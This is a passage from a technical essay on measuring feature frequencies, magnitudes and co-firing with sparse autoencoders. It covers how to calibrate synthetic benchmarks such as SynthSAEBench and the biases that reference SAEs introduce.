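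To show the possible damage, they selected locations using all the scans from an experiment, then trained a classifier on half of the scans and tested it on the other half. The classifier identified both the kind of object a volunteer was looking at and the question the volunteer was answering about it with more than 90% accuracy. Random numbers gave equivalent results. When they selected the locations with independent data, accuracy fell to chance for the question and to about 75% for the object. The circular analysis alone could not have shown that the question result was spurious and the object result was real but exaggerated.

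Researchers disagreed about how much harm this had done to the field. In *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis*, five researchers from different sides of the debate agreed that circular estimates of effect size are biased, usually upwards. One of them thought circular analysis rarely produced outright false findings, while another guessed that a third to a half of published papers contained slight distortions.

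The remedy is to measure the effect on fresh data, or to show that the selection could not have influenced the result. Fresh data work because part of the apparent effect at the selected locations comes from random noise, which will be different next time. An SAE's threshold, however, systematically removes weak firings from new tokens just as it did from the old ones. A researcher who calibrates on one half of a text collection and checks against the other half will therefore find close agreement and the same bias. For SAEs, an independent test needs a different method of measurement, or a score that the biased statistic does not affect.

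Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, describes a form of circularity in which researchers present existing knowledge as a new discovery, and estimates that it has affected more than three thousand studies in a decade. His remedy is to test each new claim against a benchmark model that already contains the known facts. This remedy does transfer to SAE research. For example, someone who claims that trees of features cause a particular SAE failure could compare two generators with the same frequencies and magnitudes, only one of which has trees. Any bias from the shared settings is then present in both generators.

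### What each encoder can detect

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest theoretical reason to distrust SAE-based calibration. For a latent to pick out only one concept, the region of activation space where the latent is active must match the region the concept occupies. The encoder's design limits the shapes that the latent's region can take.

With ReLU or JumpReLU, a latent is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest latents for each input, which makes each latent active in a set of wedges spreading out from the origin. Concepts then need to lie at different angles. They also need to have the same number of dimensions, because k is the same for every input. The researchers call this correspondence a duality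 because the encoder's design implies an assumption about the data, and knowing the data's structure helps identify a suitable encoder.

They tested it on clusters of points in a plane, each standing for a concept. Some clusters were far enough from the origin for a straight line to separate them from the rest, while those nearer the origin could not be separated this way. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 on a separable cluster but never exceeded 0.5 on an inseparable one. SpaDE, an SAE they designed to respond to distance from a learned point, reached an F1 of 1 on both kinds. A second experiment used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with intrinsic dimensions ranging from 6 to 126. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's intrinsic dimension.

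If a researcher calibrates with a ReLU SAE, the statistics describe concepts that flat boundaries can isolate, and data generated from them will contain little else. Any ReLU SAE should then do well, and the test would not measure SpaDE's ability to recover concepts missing from the data. Using a JumpReLU reference instead would not help, since its latents have the same kind of boundary. A TopK reference would at least miss different concepts.

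The form of the generator can introduce the same assumption without any SAE. SynthSAEBench generates activations by adding up fixed directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained linear classifiers on it for the 4,096 most common features, and the classifiers almost always gave a higher score to a sample containing the feature than to one without it (0.9999, where 1 is perfect). Flat boundaries are evidently enough to detect those features. Replacing every SAE-derived number in the benchmark with an independent measurement would not remove this assumption.

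It is less clear how much real language models depart from it. Each sample belongs to one cluster and contains exactly one concept, whereas an activation in a language model probably contains dozens at once. The limit of 0.5 is specific to that arrangement of clusters. Hindupur and colleagues saw similar differences on a vision model and on small transformers trained on an artificial grammar, where ReLU and JumpReLU latents picked out parts of speech less well than SpaDE's. These results are some evidence for the concern, but none of these networks is a large language model.

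### Synthetic data as a lower bound

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend unrealistic data with a different argument. They intend their benchmark, SynthSAEBench, as a lower-bound test. SAEs assume that features are linear directions, and in the benchmark this is true by construction, so an SAE that fails there is unlikely to work on a real model. They have in mind the defense that SAEs may do badly on language models because the features there are not linear directions. That defense doesn't apply to SynthSAEBench, where the best SAE reaches an F1 of only about 0.88.

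This is the reasoning behind the first test in *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, and circularity does not weaken it. If a biased reference SAE has made the data easier, a failure is even stronger evidence against the SAE being tested. An SAE that performs poorly when every firing is above 0.5 is unlikely to do better when the data also includes weaker firings.

But the argument holds only if the synthetic data is no harder than real activations in every respect that could cause the failure, and linearity is just one of those. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched the benchmark's overlap of about 0.15 to a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, but they also calculate that even ten trillion features would overlap by less than 0.1 in a space of 6,000 dimensions or more. By their own estimate, the benchmark's features overlap more than those of a large modern model. This matters because most of their SAEs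 reconstructed activations less well as they increased the overlap.

Interference also depends on how many features are active at once. With random directions, the average squared interference that one feature receives from the others is about

$$\frac{L_0 \times \overline{c^2}}{D}$$

where $D$ is the number of dimensions. The benchmark has 34 active features in 768 dimensions. A model with 6,000 dimensions would have as much interference, relative to the size of its features, if about 270 were active per token. Nobody knows the true number for a real model, so the benchmark could be harder than a large model or easier. An SAE's L0 would be an obvious way to fill the gap, but it would bring the circularity back in.

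The SAE's width raises a similar doubt. The recommended test SAE has only one latent for every four features, so it can improve its reconstruction by blending several features into one latent, which lowers its other scores. An SAE with enough latents might not fail in this way. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that SAEs for language models have the same shortage of latents, and that the test is meant to expose blending. They regard imperfect recovery "not as a confound but as the target problem", and want methods that find clean features even with too few latents.

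This is a good reason to include narrow SAEs in a benchmark, but it changes the argument. Testing a narrow SAE in a crowded space replaces the best-case scenario with one that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider realistic. Whether the SAE's failure carries over to language models then depends on how realistic the crowding and the four-to-one shortage of latents are. The lower-bound argument was supposed to avoid these questions of calibration.

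They also conclude that the bottleneck lies in the SAEs and their training, not in the linear representation hypothesis. The benchmark supports only the first half of this conclusion. It shows that SAEs can fail even when every feature is a linear direction, but in a real model, features that are not linear directions could also cause failures. A cleaner lower-bound test would give the SAE at least as many latents as there are features and spread the directions over more dimensions. If the SAE still failed, neither crowding nor a shortage of latents could explain the failure.

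## Measuring how often features fire and how strongly

Even a lower-bound test needs a firing frequency and a magnitude for every planted feature, and a reference SAE is the quickest way to get both. The researcher picks an SAE for the layer of interest, runs it over a large sample of text, and records how often and how strongly each latent fires. A generator rarely has as many features as the SAE has latents, so the researcher fits a curve to the frequencies and a distribution to the magnitudes, and draws the planted values from these. Every step can introduce errors, which are not always visible in the final numbers.

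### Counting firings

Counting how often a feature fires is the easiest part to get right. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) measured frequencies on 500,000 randomly chosen token positions. One latent, which responded to a raised hemidiaphragm (half of the main breathing muscle), fired on 159 of them, or 0.03%. If firings are independent, the standard error of that count is about 13, or 8%.

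Measuring how often a feature fires takes more text when the feature is rarer. The rarest feature that Korznikov and colleagues could plant fires once in about 316,000 tokens. In a sample of 500,000 tokens it would fire 1.6 times on average, and in about a fifth of such samples it would never fire and would look dead. In the 20 million tokens that Lieberum and colleagues used for Gemma Scope, it would fire about 63 times. The uncertainty is larger than it would be if firings were independent, because tokens from the same document share a topic. Comparing a feature's frequency in two separate sets of documents gives an estimate of this extra uncertainty.

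Rarity alone is not a good reason to discard a latent as noise. The rare hemidiaphragm latent was one of the most interpretable in its SAE, and the radiology study found no correlation between frequency and interpretability. Frequency also depends on the text used to measure it. A latent for legal language will fire more often on contracts than on recipes, so a researcher should report the text along with the frequencies.

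### The total is the trainer's choice

A token with 50 active latents adds one to 50 separate counts. The frequencies of an SAE with $M$ latents therefore add up to its L0:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i = L_0, \qquad \text{average frequency} = \frac{L_0}{M}$$

Whoever trains the SAE chooses both numbers on the right. In a TopK SAE, k sets L0 directly. For L1 and JumpReLU SAEs, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a controller that adjusts the sparsity penalty during training until L0 reaches a target. McDougall and colleagues used a training objective with a penalty proportional to $(\|f\|_0 - L_0^\star)^2$, where $\|f\|_0$ is the number of active latents and $L_0^\star$ is the target.

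Suppose two SAEs on the same layer each have 16,384 latents, but one was trained to an L0 of 20 and the other to an L0 of 100. Their latents will fire on an average of 0.12% and 0.61% of tokens, respectively. This fivefold difference comes from the trainers' choice of L0, not from the language model. In Gemma Scope 2, every layer has SAEs with about 16,000 and 256,000 latents, at L0 targets of 10 and 100. The highest average frequency among these four combinations is 160 times the lowest.

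Choosing the SAE with the best reconstruction does not solve the problem. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) demonstrates this in a toy experiment with a small network that had eight dimensions for 32 features. The network represented 22 of them well and dropped the other ten. Each feature was active on 5% of inputs, so an average of 1.6 were active at once. Bal trained TopK SAEs on the network's activations. Reconstruction error with k = 13 was about a thirtieth of the error with k = 4, but the SAE matched only 11% of the well-represented features, compared with all of them at k = 4. Frequencies taken from the k = 13 SAE would add up to an average of 12.9 active features per input, eight times the true number. Those from the k = 4 SAE would add up to 4, which is also too high.

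The same sum is a quick check on a generator's settings. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 frequencies log-uniformly between $10^{-5.5}$ and $10^{-1.2}$. The mean of a log-uniform distribution is the difference between its endpoints divided by the difference between their natural logarithms, so the expected total is

$$3200 \times \frac{10^{-1.2} - 10^{-5.5}}{4.3 \times \ln 10} \approx 3200 \times 0.00637 \approx 20.4$$

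The total of 20.4 agrees with the stated L0 of 20, give or take about 0.7 depending on the random draw. But this check barely tests rare features. The 35% of features that fire less than once in 10,000 samples together contribute only 0.03 to the total, so a generator could have the right L0 even if it got those features completely wrong.

### Features too rare for the SAE's width

A narrow SAE has too few latents to represent rare features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) analyzes the simplest case, in which each feature is a single direction with magnitude 1 and features do not interfere. If a feature has no latent, the SAE incurs a loss of 1 every time the feature occurs. If it has one, the loss is only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$. Giving feature $i$ a latent therefore lowers the average loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$,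 where $p_i$ is the probability that the feature occurs, so an SAE with $N$ latents does best by assigning them to the $N$ most common features.

By this rule, an SAE with 800 latents would learn the most common quarter of the 3,200 log-uniform features above. The rarest feature it learned would fire on about one sample in 190, so synthetic data calibrated on this SAE would include no features rarer than that. The gap would be hard to notice from the SAE because the 2,400 missing features account for only 8% of all firings.

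Real SAEs cut off the tail less cleanly. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with fewer latents than there are features merges parts of correlated features. They consider it almost certain that language models have correlated features and that SAEs trained on them have too few latents. The frequency of a merged latent may not match that of any feature. For example, if two features each fire on 10% of tokens and coincide on 8%, a latent that responds to either will fire on 12%. Latents can also fail to fire where they should, which *A Is for Absorption* calls feature absorption, and their frequencies are then too low.

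A wider reference SAE captures more of the rarely firing features, but measuring their frequencies takes more text. Comparing several widths on the same layer, as in the Gemma Scope histograms, shows whether the lower end of the frequency range depends on the width.

### Dead latents

Latents that never fire, called dead latents, complicate the fit because zero has no logarithm. Researchers usually leave them out, which raises the average firing frequency. For example, if an SAE has 16,384 latents and an L0 of 100, and 70% of its latents are dead, the live ones fire on 2.0% of tokens on average, compared with 0.61% for the full set. Replacing the zeros with a tiny number is worse, because the fitted curve then bends down to fit latents that represent nothing.

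The number of dead latents depends heavily on the activations. With identical settings, *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* found almost none on GPT-2 but more than 70% on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins. The explanation begins with the value a latent computes before its threshold. At the start of training it is

$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

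where $w_i$ is the latent's encoder vector, $x$ is the activation and $\mu$ is the mean activation. The first term is the same for every token. If $\mu$ is large compared with the variation around it, this constant decides the latent's fate: latents that point along the mean fire on nearly everything, and latents that point against it never fire. With a ratio $\gamma$ between the size of the mean and the size of the variation, the expected share of latents that no input can activate is about $\Phi(-4.26/\gamma)$ for a sample of 100,000 tokens. ($\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value.) That is almost zero when $\gamma$ is 1 and about 20% when $\gamma$ is 5.

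Training can revive these latents, but only slowly, as the SAE's bias learns the mean. Subtracting the mean beforehand reduced the initial death rate on AlphaFold3 from 98% to under 5%. A researcher who does this needs to add the mean back into the generator as an offset, accounting for the part that comes from the features themselves because their magnitudes are never negative. The correction is less important for language models, because the same researchers found settings that left no dead latents for every language model they tried. Death rates can still differ between layers. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* reports between 6 and 422 dead latents per layer, out of 2,048, for six layers of Pythia-70M.

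### Dense latents

At the frequent end of the curve, some latents fire on 10% to 50% of tokens, far more often than a sparse feature should, and researchers have wondered whether they are accidents of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* and found that something in the model produces them. They removed the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left, which had far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE still learned dense latents.

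The measured frequencies of dense latents can still be wrong. Sun and colleagues found that dense latents tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, so that two latents cover one line. SAE latents cannot be negative, so a quantity that can be positive or negative needs one latent for each sign. If such a quantity is always present, and is large enough to register on 40% of tokens in each direction, the SAE will have two features with frequencies of 40%, although the model has a single signal that is always on. If a generator plants them as two independent features, they will fire together on 16% of samples and largely cancel out. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that the two members of a real pair never fire together. It also reports that SAEs with different random starting weights find the same dense subspace but divide it into different latents, so the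 frequency of any one dense latent depends partly on those weights.

McDougall and colleagues penalised frequent latents, which gives tidier statistics but may be a mistake. A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* objected that the penalty could split a genuinely dense or multi-dimensional feature into several rarer latents, which would look more interpretable but match the model less well. Given the evidence from Sun and colleagues, it seems better to measure the dense subspace separately, plant it as a signed component, and fit the frequency curve to the remaining latents.

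### Several latents for one feature

An SAE can use many more than two latents to represent a feature with several dimensions. An object's colour, for example, might correspond to a position on a circle, making colour a single feature that occupies a plane. Researchers call such a shape a feature manifold. Michaud and colleagues trained L1 SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, each covering a shorter arc, and levelled off only after dozens.

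This could seriously distort the measured frequencies. If a circular feature is active on 20% of tokens and 24 latents divide it into separate arcs, each latent will fire on about 0.8% of tokens and be counted as its own feature. A generator calibrated on these frequencies would have too many moderately rare features and be missing one common feature.

To find out when this happens at scale, Michaud and colleagues adapted a capacity-allocation model from earlier work by Ari Brill on neural networks. An SAE has $N$ latents to distribute, and gives $n_i$ of them to feature $i$. The aim is to minimise

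$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on feature $i$ when it has $n_i$ latents. They assume that frequencies follow a power law, $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that each extra latent helps less than the one before, with $L(n) = n^{-\beta}$. At the optimum, one more latent must be equally useful wherever it goes, which gives

$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

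If $\beta$ is 0.05, a feature that is 100 times as common as another gets about 80 times as many latents.

When $\alpha < \beta$, the number of features the SAE discovers grows in proportion to its width $N$. When $\beta < \alpha$, common manifolds keep absorbing latents, and the number of discovered features grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a tenfold increase in width yields only about five times as many features. Even a single manifold can have this effect: in one simulation where the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were single directions, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features.

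The model assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. Neither assumption holds exactly. The value of $\beta$ is also uncertain. Michaud and colleagues measured about 0.05 on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. But when the points also varied in distance from the centre, which they consider more realistic, extra latents stopped helping after about two per dimension, one for each sign. A circular feature would then use about four latents, which would still distort its frequency, but far less than 24 would.

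### Fitting an exponent to the frequencies

A researcher building a generator with power-law frequencies would need the other exponent, $\alpha$. In an appendix, Michaud and colleagues sorted the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by frequency and measured the slope of frequency against rank on logarithmic axes, between the 100th latent and the 10,000th. The slope was −0.74 for an SAE with about 16,000 latents and −0.57 for one with about 32,000. They concluded that $\alpha$ would be roughly 0.5 to 0.7 if each latent matched one feature.

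This does not follow from their formula. The slope of $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ is $-(1+\alpha)$, so the measured slopes give an $\alpha$ between −0.43 and −0.26. The error matters because an $\alpha$ of 0.5 to 0.7 would be well above the $\beta$ of 0.05 for hollow spheres, and would put SAEs in the regime where manifolds absorb most of the latents. A negative $\alpha$ can't exceed any positive $\beta$, and their derivation requires $\alpha$ to be positive.

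The slopes are useful, although they may partly reflect where the fit ends. The 10,000th latent is about 60% of the way down the list in the narrower SAE but only 30% in the wider one. If the frequencies fall sharply near the end of each list, the narrower SAE will appear to have a steeper curve.

Michaud and colleagues also offer an estimate that does not use an SAE, which they call highly speculative. If a language model improves with size because it learns ever rarer features, the rate of improvement reveals how quickly frequencies fall. Published rates imply an $\alpha$ of 0.07 or 0.34, and therefore a slope of −1.07 or −1.34. The consequences for a generator are large:

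| Slope | Origin | How many times as often the 100th feature fires as the 10,000th |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | SynthSAEBench setting | 10 |
| −0.57 | Gemma Scope SAE, 32,000 latents | 14 |
| −0.74 | Gemma Scope SAE, 16,000 latents | 30 |
| −1.07 | Rate of improvement with model size | 138 |
| −1.34 | Rate of improvement with model size | 479 |

The Gemma Scope slopes give some support to SynthSAEBench's exponent of 0.5, which is far from the value of about 1 that Ayonrinde fitted to other SAEs. But Michaud and colleagues say they don't know the true feature frequencies or the geometry of real manifolds, and they leave open which regime SAEs are in. A researcher who needs an exponent would do better to test several values from this range than to pick one.

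### How an L1 penalty shrinks magnitudes

Magnitudes have a bias that is easier to calculate. Suppose one feature is active with true magnitude $c$, and a latent with a decoder column of length 1 points exactly along it. If the latent outputs $z$, the training loss is

$$(c - z)^2 + \lambda z, \qquad z \ge 0$$

The derivative with respect to $z$ is $-2(c - z) + \lambda$, which is zero when

$$z = c - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

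The penalty therefore subtracts the same amount from every magnitude. If $c$ is below $\lambda/2$, the formula gives a negative number, so the latent's optimal output is zero. With $\lambda = 1$, a magnitude of 5 becomes 4.5, a loss of 10%, while a magnitude of 1 becomes 0.5, a loss of half. A magnitude of 0.4 becomes zero, so that firing is also left out of the frequency count.

The distribution of recorded magnitudes can look correct even when the recorded firing frequency is much too low. In the earlier threshold example, magnitudes followed an exponential distribution with mean 1. An L1 SAE with $\lambda = 1$ would miss the 39% of firings below 0.5 and subtract 0.5 from the rest, and the remaining magnitudes would again follow an exponential distribution with mean 1.

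*Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* derives the same result for a loss that averages the squared error over $d$ dimensions, where the reduction is $\lambda d/2$. For its SAEs on Pythia-70M, with 512 dimensions and a penalty coefficient of 0.002, the reduction is 0.51. In five of the six layers, the reconstructions were on average 84% to 89% as long as the original activations.

Length is a rough measure of shrinkage, though. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out that an imperfect SAE produces reconstructions that are too short even without a penalty, because they lack whatever the SAE failed to capture. A better measure is the single factor $s$ by which all reconstructions should be multiplied to minimise the error:

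$$s = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\hat a \cdot a]}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat a\|^2}$$

If $s$ is above 1, the SAE is shrinking its outputs. In tests on a small one-layer model, L1 SAEs shrank their outputs more as the penalty increased, while Gated SAEs were close to unbiased. A Gated SAE uses one path to decide which latents fire and another to set their magnitudes, and the L1 penalty applies only to the first.

### Cut-offs in JumpReLU and TopK

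JumpReLU leaves values above the threshold unchanged, so it causes no shrinkage of the L1 kind, but it still loses weak firings:

| True magnitude | L1, λ = 1 | JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

A histogram of the JumpReLU magnitudes stops abruptly at 0.5, so a researcher can see where values are missing. The L1 magnitudes continue smoothly down to zero, so a researcher can't tell from their histogram that any values were lost.

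TopK keeps only the k largest latents on each token, so the magnitude a feature needs to survive varies between tokens. With k = 3, a feature of magnitude 2 survives on a token where the other features have magnitudes 5, 1 and 0.5, but not on one where they have magnitudes 5, 4 and 3. Its measured frequency therefore depends on how many stronger features usually appear with it. If a token has only one real feature, latents activated by weak interference can fill the other two places. This adds false activations at the low end of the magnitude distribution, where TopK also removes real ones. BatchTopK selects latents across a whole batch, so whether a feature survives still depends on the other activations.

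### Putting magnitudes in the right units

A latent's contribution to the reconstruction is its output multiplied by its decoder column. An output of 2 with a column of length 3 contributes as much as an output of 6 with a column of length 1. This is why L1 SAEs need columns of fixed length. *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) sets this length to 1.

Not every SAE follows this convention. McDougall and colleagues rescale the columns to length 1 after each training step. Michaud and colleagues instead leave the lengths free and multiply each output by the length of its column inside the penalty, so shrinking the outputs and lengthening the columns to compensate no longer lowers the penalty. The generator uses unit vectors, so the magnitude to record is always the output times the length of the column. If the column lengths are free, raw outputs can differ in magnitude solely because the columns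 differ in length.

The measured magnitude of a feature also depends on the scale of the input. McDougall and colleagues divide all activations by a constant before training, so that their mean squared length is 1, and then convert the trained SAE back to the original scale. If a researcher skips this conversion for activations with a typical length of 28, a feature with a magnitude of 4.8 will appear to have a magnitude of 0.17.

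### What the length of an activation can settle

The average length of raw activations provides a weak check on the magnitudes without an SAE. It is weak because, as the earlier calculation for SynthSAEBench-16k showed, average length determines only the product of L0 and the mean squared magnitude. The benchmark's 34 active features, with magnitudes near 4.8, give a length of about 28, but 136 features with magnitudes near 2.4 would give the same length.

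The variation in length does not show whether a real model has a few strong features active or many weaker ones that tend to fire together. If features fire independently in random directions, the standard deviation of the length would be about 2.5 with 34 active features but only 1.4 with 136, since fluctuations in many weak features average out. The benchmark's standard deviation is 5, the same as in the layer of Pythia-160m that it imitates. That is twice the figure for 34 independent features, presumably because the trees and correlations make features fire together.

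The length check can also mislead someone who uses it to correct an SAE's magnitudes. If reconstructions are 87% as long as the activations, multiplying every magnitude by 1.15 will restore the average length. But some of the missing length comes from features for which the SAE has no latent, and the correction adds that length to the existing latents.

### Corrections and what they assume

Researchers can undo some of the shrinkage after training. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* gives each latent a scaling factor, freezes the encoder so that the same latents fire, and trains the factors without the sparsity penalty. Scaling alone reduced the reconstruction error by 6%, and retraining the decoder as well reduced it by about 9%. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) used the same approach on SAEs after pruning some of their latents.

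A scaling factor corrects shrinkage properly only if the shrinkage is proportional to magnitude, but the derivation above gives a constant reduction. Suppose a feature's true magnitudes are 5 and 1, and the SAE records 4.5 and 0.5. The best single factor is 1.12, which yields 5.05 and 0.56. The strong firing is about right, but the weak one is 44% too low. The distribution of corrected magnitudes would be too wide, even if its average looked reasonable.

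In the Pythia-70M results, latents that fired more often needed larger scaling factors, even after allowing for their strength. This suggests that the simple derivation, which implies that a feature's frequency should not affect its shrinkage, leaves something out. Noise in the encoder's input, mostly interference from other features, also causes error by lowering the magnitudes the encoder learns to output for a latent. Retraining the decoder cannot fix this, and letting the encoder change caused sparsity to collapse, which made the frequencies unusable.

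For each token, Gao and colleagues kept the decoder and the list of active latents fixed and searched for the non-negative magnitudes that gave the best reconstruction. This refitting can undo a constant reduction in magnitude as well as a proportional one. On average it raised the magnitudes of ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty but not those of TopK SAEs. Bal repeated the test on the toy network described above, with about four latents active per input. Refitting raised the L1 magnitudes by 22.5% and closed 91% of the reconstruction gap, while the TopK magnitudes changed by 0.05%.

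Refitting assumes that the SAE has the right directions and has activated the right latents. If a feature is active but its latent is not, refitting inflates nearby latents to compensate, making their magnitudes less accurate. Starting with a TopK or JumpReLU SAE avoids most of the shrinkage and makes refitting less necessary. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists these among the standard remedies, along with Gated and BatchTopK SAEs. However, all four still have to select which latents are active, so they still miss some weak firings.

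A JumpReLU SAE stores each latent's threshold, so a researcher can try to estimate the missing part by fitting a distribution to the magnitudes above the threshold and extending it below. If the magnitudes in the threshold example really are exponential, subtracting 0.5 from the observed average of 1.5 recovers the true mean of 1, and dividing the observed frequency by 0.61 recovers the true frequency. But the correction depends on the assumed shape. The observed magnitudes would look the same if the feature had no weak firings at all, or twice as many as the exponential curve predicts. The threshold also applies to the encoder's output, which includes interference, so some firings with a true magnitude above 0.5 will fall below it, and the cutoff will be less sharp than the calculation assumes.

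## Measuring which features fire together and how their directions lie

A generator with the right frequencies and magnitudes can still combine features wrongly. It must also reproduce which features tend to fire on the same tokens and how their directions lie relative to one another. A reference SAE's firing record provides estimates of the first, and its decoder columns provide estimates of the second, but the SAE's mistakes can change even the sign of a correlation.

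### From a firing record to a correlation

To measure co-firing, a researcher runs the reference SAE over text and counts, for each pair of latents, the tokens on which both are active. The count alone mostly reflects how common the two latents are. The phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, corrects for this:

$$\phi_{ij} = \frac{p_{ij} - p_i\,p_j}{\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)\,p_j(1-p_j)}}$$

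Here $p_{ij}$ is the share of tokens on which both latents fire. Independent latents have a phi of 0.

Other measures of co-firing keep different information. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) compared latents in adjacent layers of GPT-2. Among other measures, it used how often the later latent fired when the earlier one did, and the reverse. Within a single layer, these two shares would help find hierarchies, because "golden retriever" implies "dog" but not the reverse. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) used mutual information, kept the top 1% of pairs, and grouped the latents into 814 clusters. Mutual information is never negative, so it does not distinguish latents that fire together more often than chance from those that do so less often.

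Phi is easy to misread for rare latents because its range depends on how often they fire. Two latents that each fire on 0.3% of tokens and never fire together have a phi of only −0.003, the lowest possible value at those frequencies. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, reports an average absolute phi of 0.00227 for an SAE on GPT-2 large with 20,480 latents, which fire on 0.31% of tokens on average. Much of that average could come from pairs that never fire together.

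The average also depends on training. Levinson added a penalty on decoder columns that a second, smaller SAE could easily rebuild, and the average changed by −7.5% to +3.8%, depending on the settings. The largest reduction may be overstated, because four other SAEs trained without the penalty averaged 0.00215, close to the 0.0021 of the best penalised one.

### Turning correlations into firings

The generator must then produce firings that have both the right frequencies and the right correlations. SynthSAEBench does this by thresholding correlated bell curves, a method known as a Gaussian copula. With $g$ for the bell-curve values and $\Sigma$ for their correlation matrix, the rule is:

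$$g \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma), \qquad z_i = 1 \ \text{ if } \ g_i > \tau_i, \qquad \tau_i = \Phi^{-1}(1-p_i)$$

Feature $i$ fires when $z_i = 1$. A feature that fires on 10% of samples has a threshold of 1.28, and one that fires on 0.01% has a threshold of 3.72.

A full $\Sigma$ for 16,384 features has about 134 million separate correlations. The benchmark uses a low-rank form instead:

$$\Sigma = FF^\top + \operatorname{diag}(\delta), \qquad \delta_i = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{r} F_{ik}^2, \qquad g = F\varepsilon + \sqrt{\delta}\odot\eta$$

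The vector $\varepsilon$ contains the $r$ shared factors, and $\eta$ contains one private random number per feature. With $r = 25$, the matrix $F$ has about 410,000 entries.

In the benchmark, each entry of $F$ is a standard bell-curve draw multiplied by a scale $s$ of 0.1. The correlation between $g_i$ and $g_j$ is $\sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$, a sum of 25 products that each have mean 0 and standard deviation $0.1^2 = 0.01$. The typical correlation of about 0.05 mentioned earlier is the standard deviation of this sum:

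$$s^2\sqrt{r} = 0.01 \times \sqrt{25} = 0.05$$

The correlations between actual firings are weaker still. If two features each fire on 1% of samples and their bell-curve values have a correlation of 0.05, they fire together about 1.4 times as often as expected by chance, and their phi is about 0.004. If each fires on 0.1% of samples, with the same correlation, they fire together 1.7 times as often as expected by chance, and their phi is 0.0007. Putting a measured phi straight into $\Sigma$ would therefore make the features far too independent. The correct entry is the correlation at which the two bell-curve values exceed their thresholds together as often as the latents fired together.

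Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the scale from 0 to 0.25 and found only modest effects, but the effective range was narrower. Their generator shrinks the whole of $F$ if any $\delta_i$ falls below 0.01. With 16,384 features, this should happen at any scale above about 0.13, and typical correlations then stay near 0.08 however high the nominal scale. Their test of different ranks used a scale of 0.075, where the same formula gives typical correlations of 0.006 at rank 1 and 0.056 at rank 100. Neither test gives much evidence about strong correlations outside the trees.

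Stronger correlations could greatly affect whether an SAE recovers features. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) studies a training algorithm that provably recovers features, and finds that it succeeds only when co-occurrence, on the paper's own measure, stays below $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ features, or about 0.008 for 16,384 features. Other SAEs may not have the same limit, but it suggests that a fairly small error in measured co-firing could change a test's result.

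The copula also cannot represent every pattern. For a child feature to fire only when its parent does, their bell-curve values must have a correlation of 1. Two children of the same parent, such as "dog" and "bird", would then have a correlation of 1 with each other, so they could not be mutually exclusive as they should be. The benchmark therefore needs separate trees.

### Too many pairs to count

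There is too little text to measure how often every pair of latents fires together. Two independent latents that each fire on one token in 10,000 fire together once in 100 million tokens on average. Estimating that rate to within about 10% would take 100 co-occurrences, or 10 billion tokens.

It is still easy to detect when two latents fire together far more often than chance. If the same two latents had a phi of 0.1, they would fire together about 1,000 times in 100 million tokens. It is nearly impossible to detect when two latents fire together less often than chance, because 37% of independent pairs would also never fire together in a sample of that size. A table of measured correlations is therefore much more reliable for features that tend to fire together than for features that exclude each other.

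Small samples also make unrelated latents look correlated. If all 16,384 latents fired independently, each on one token in 10,000, about 1.3 million pairs would fire together once by chance in a million tokens. Each of those pairs would appear to fire together 100 times as often as expected. Levinson describes a scan of Gemma 2 9B as underpowered for a similar reason. It used 5 million tokens for 65,536 latents, which form about 2.1 billion pairs.

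One way around the problem is to count co-occurrences over longer stretches of text. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) studied a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents on 50,000 documents, and counted two latents as co-occurring if both fired in the same block of 256 tokens. In up to 200,000 such blocks, two independent latents that each fire on one token in 10,000 would share a block about 128 times but a token only about 0.5 times, assuming their firings are spread evenly.

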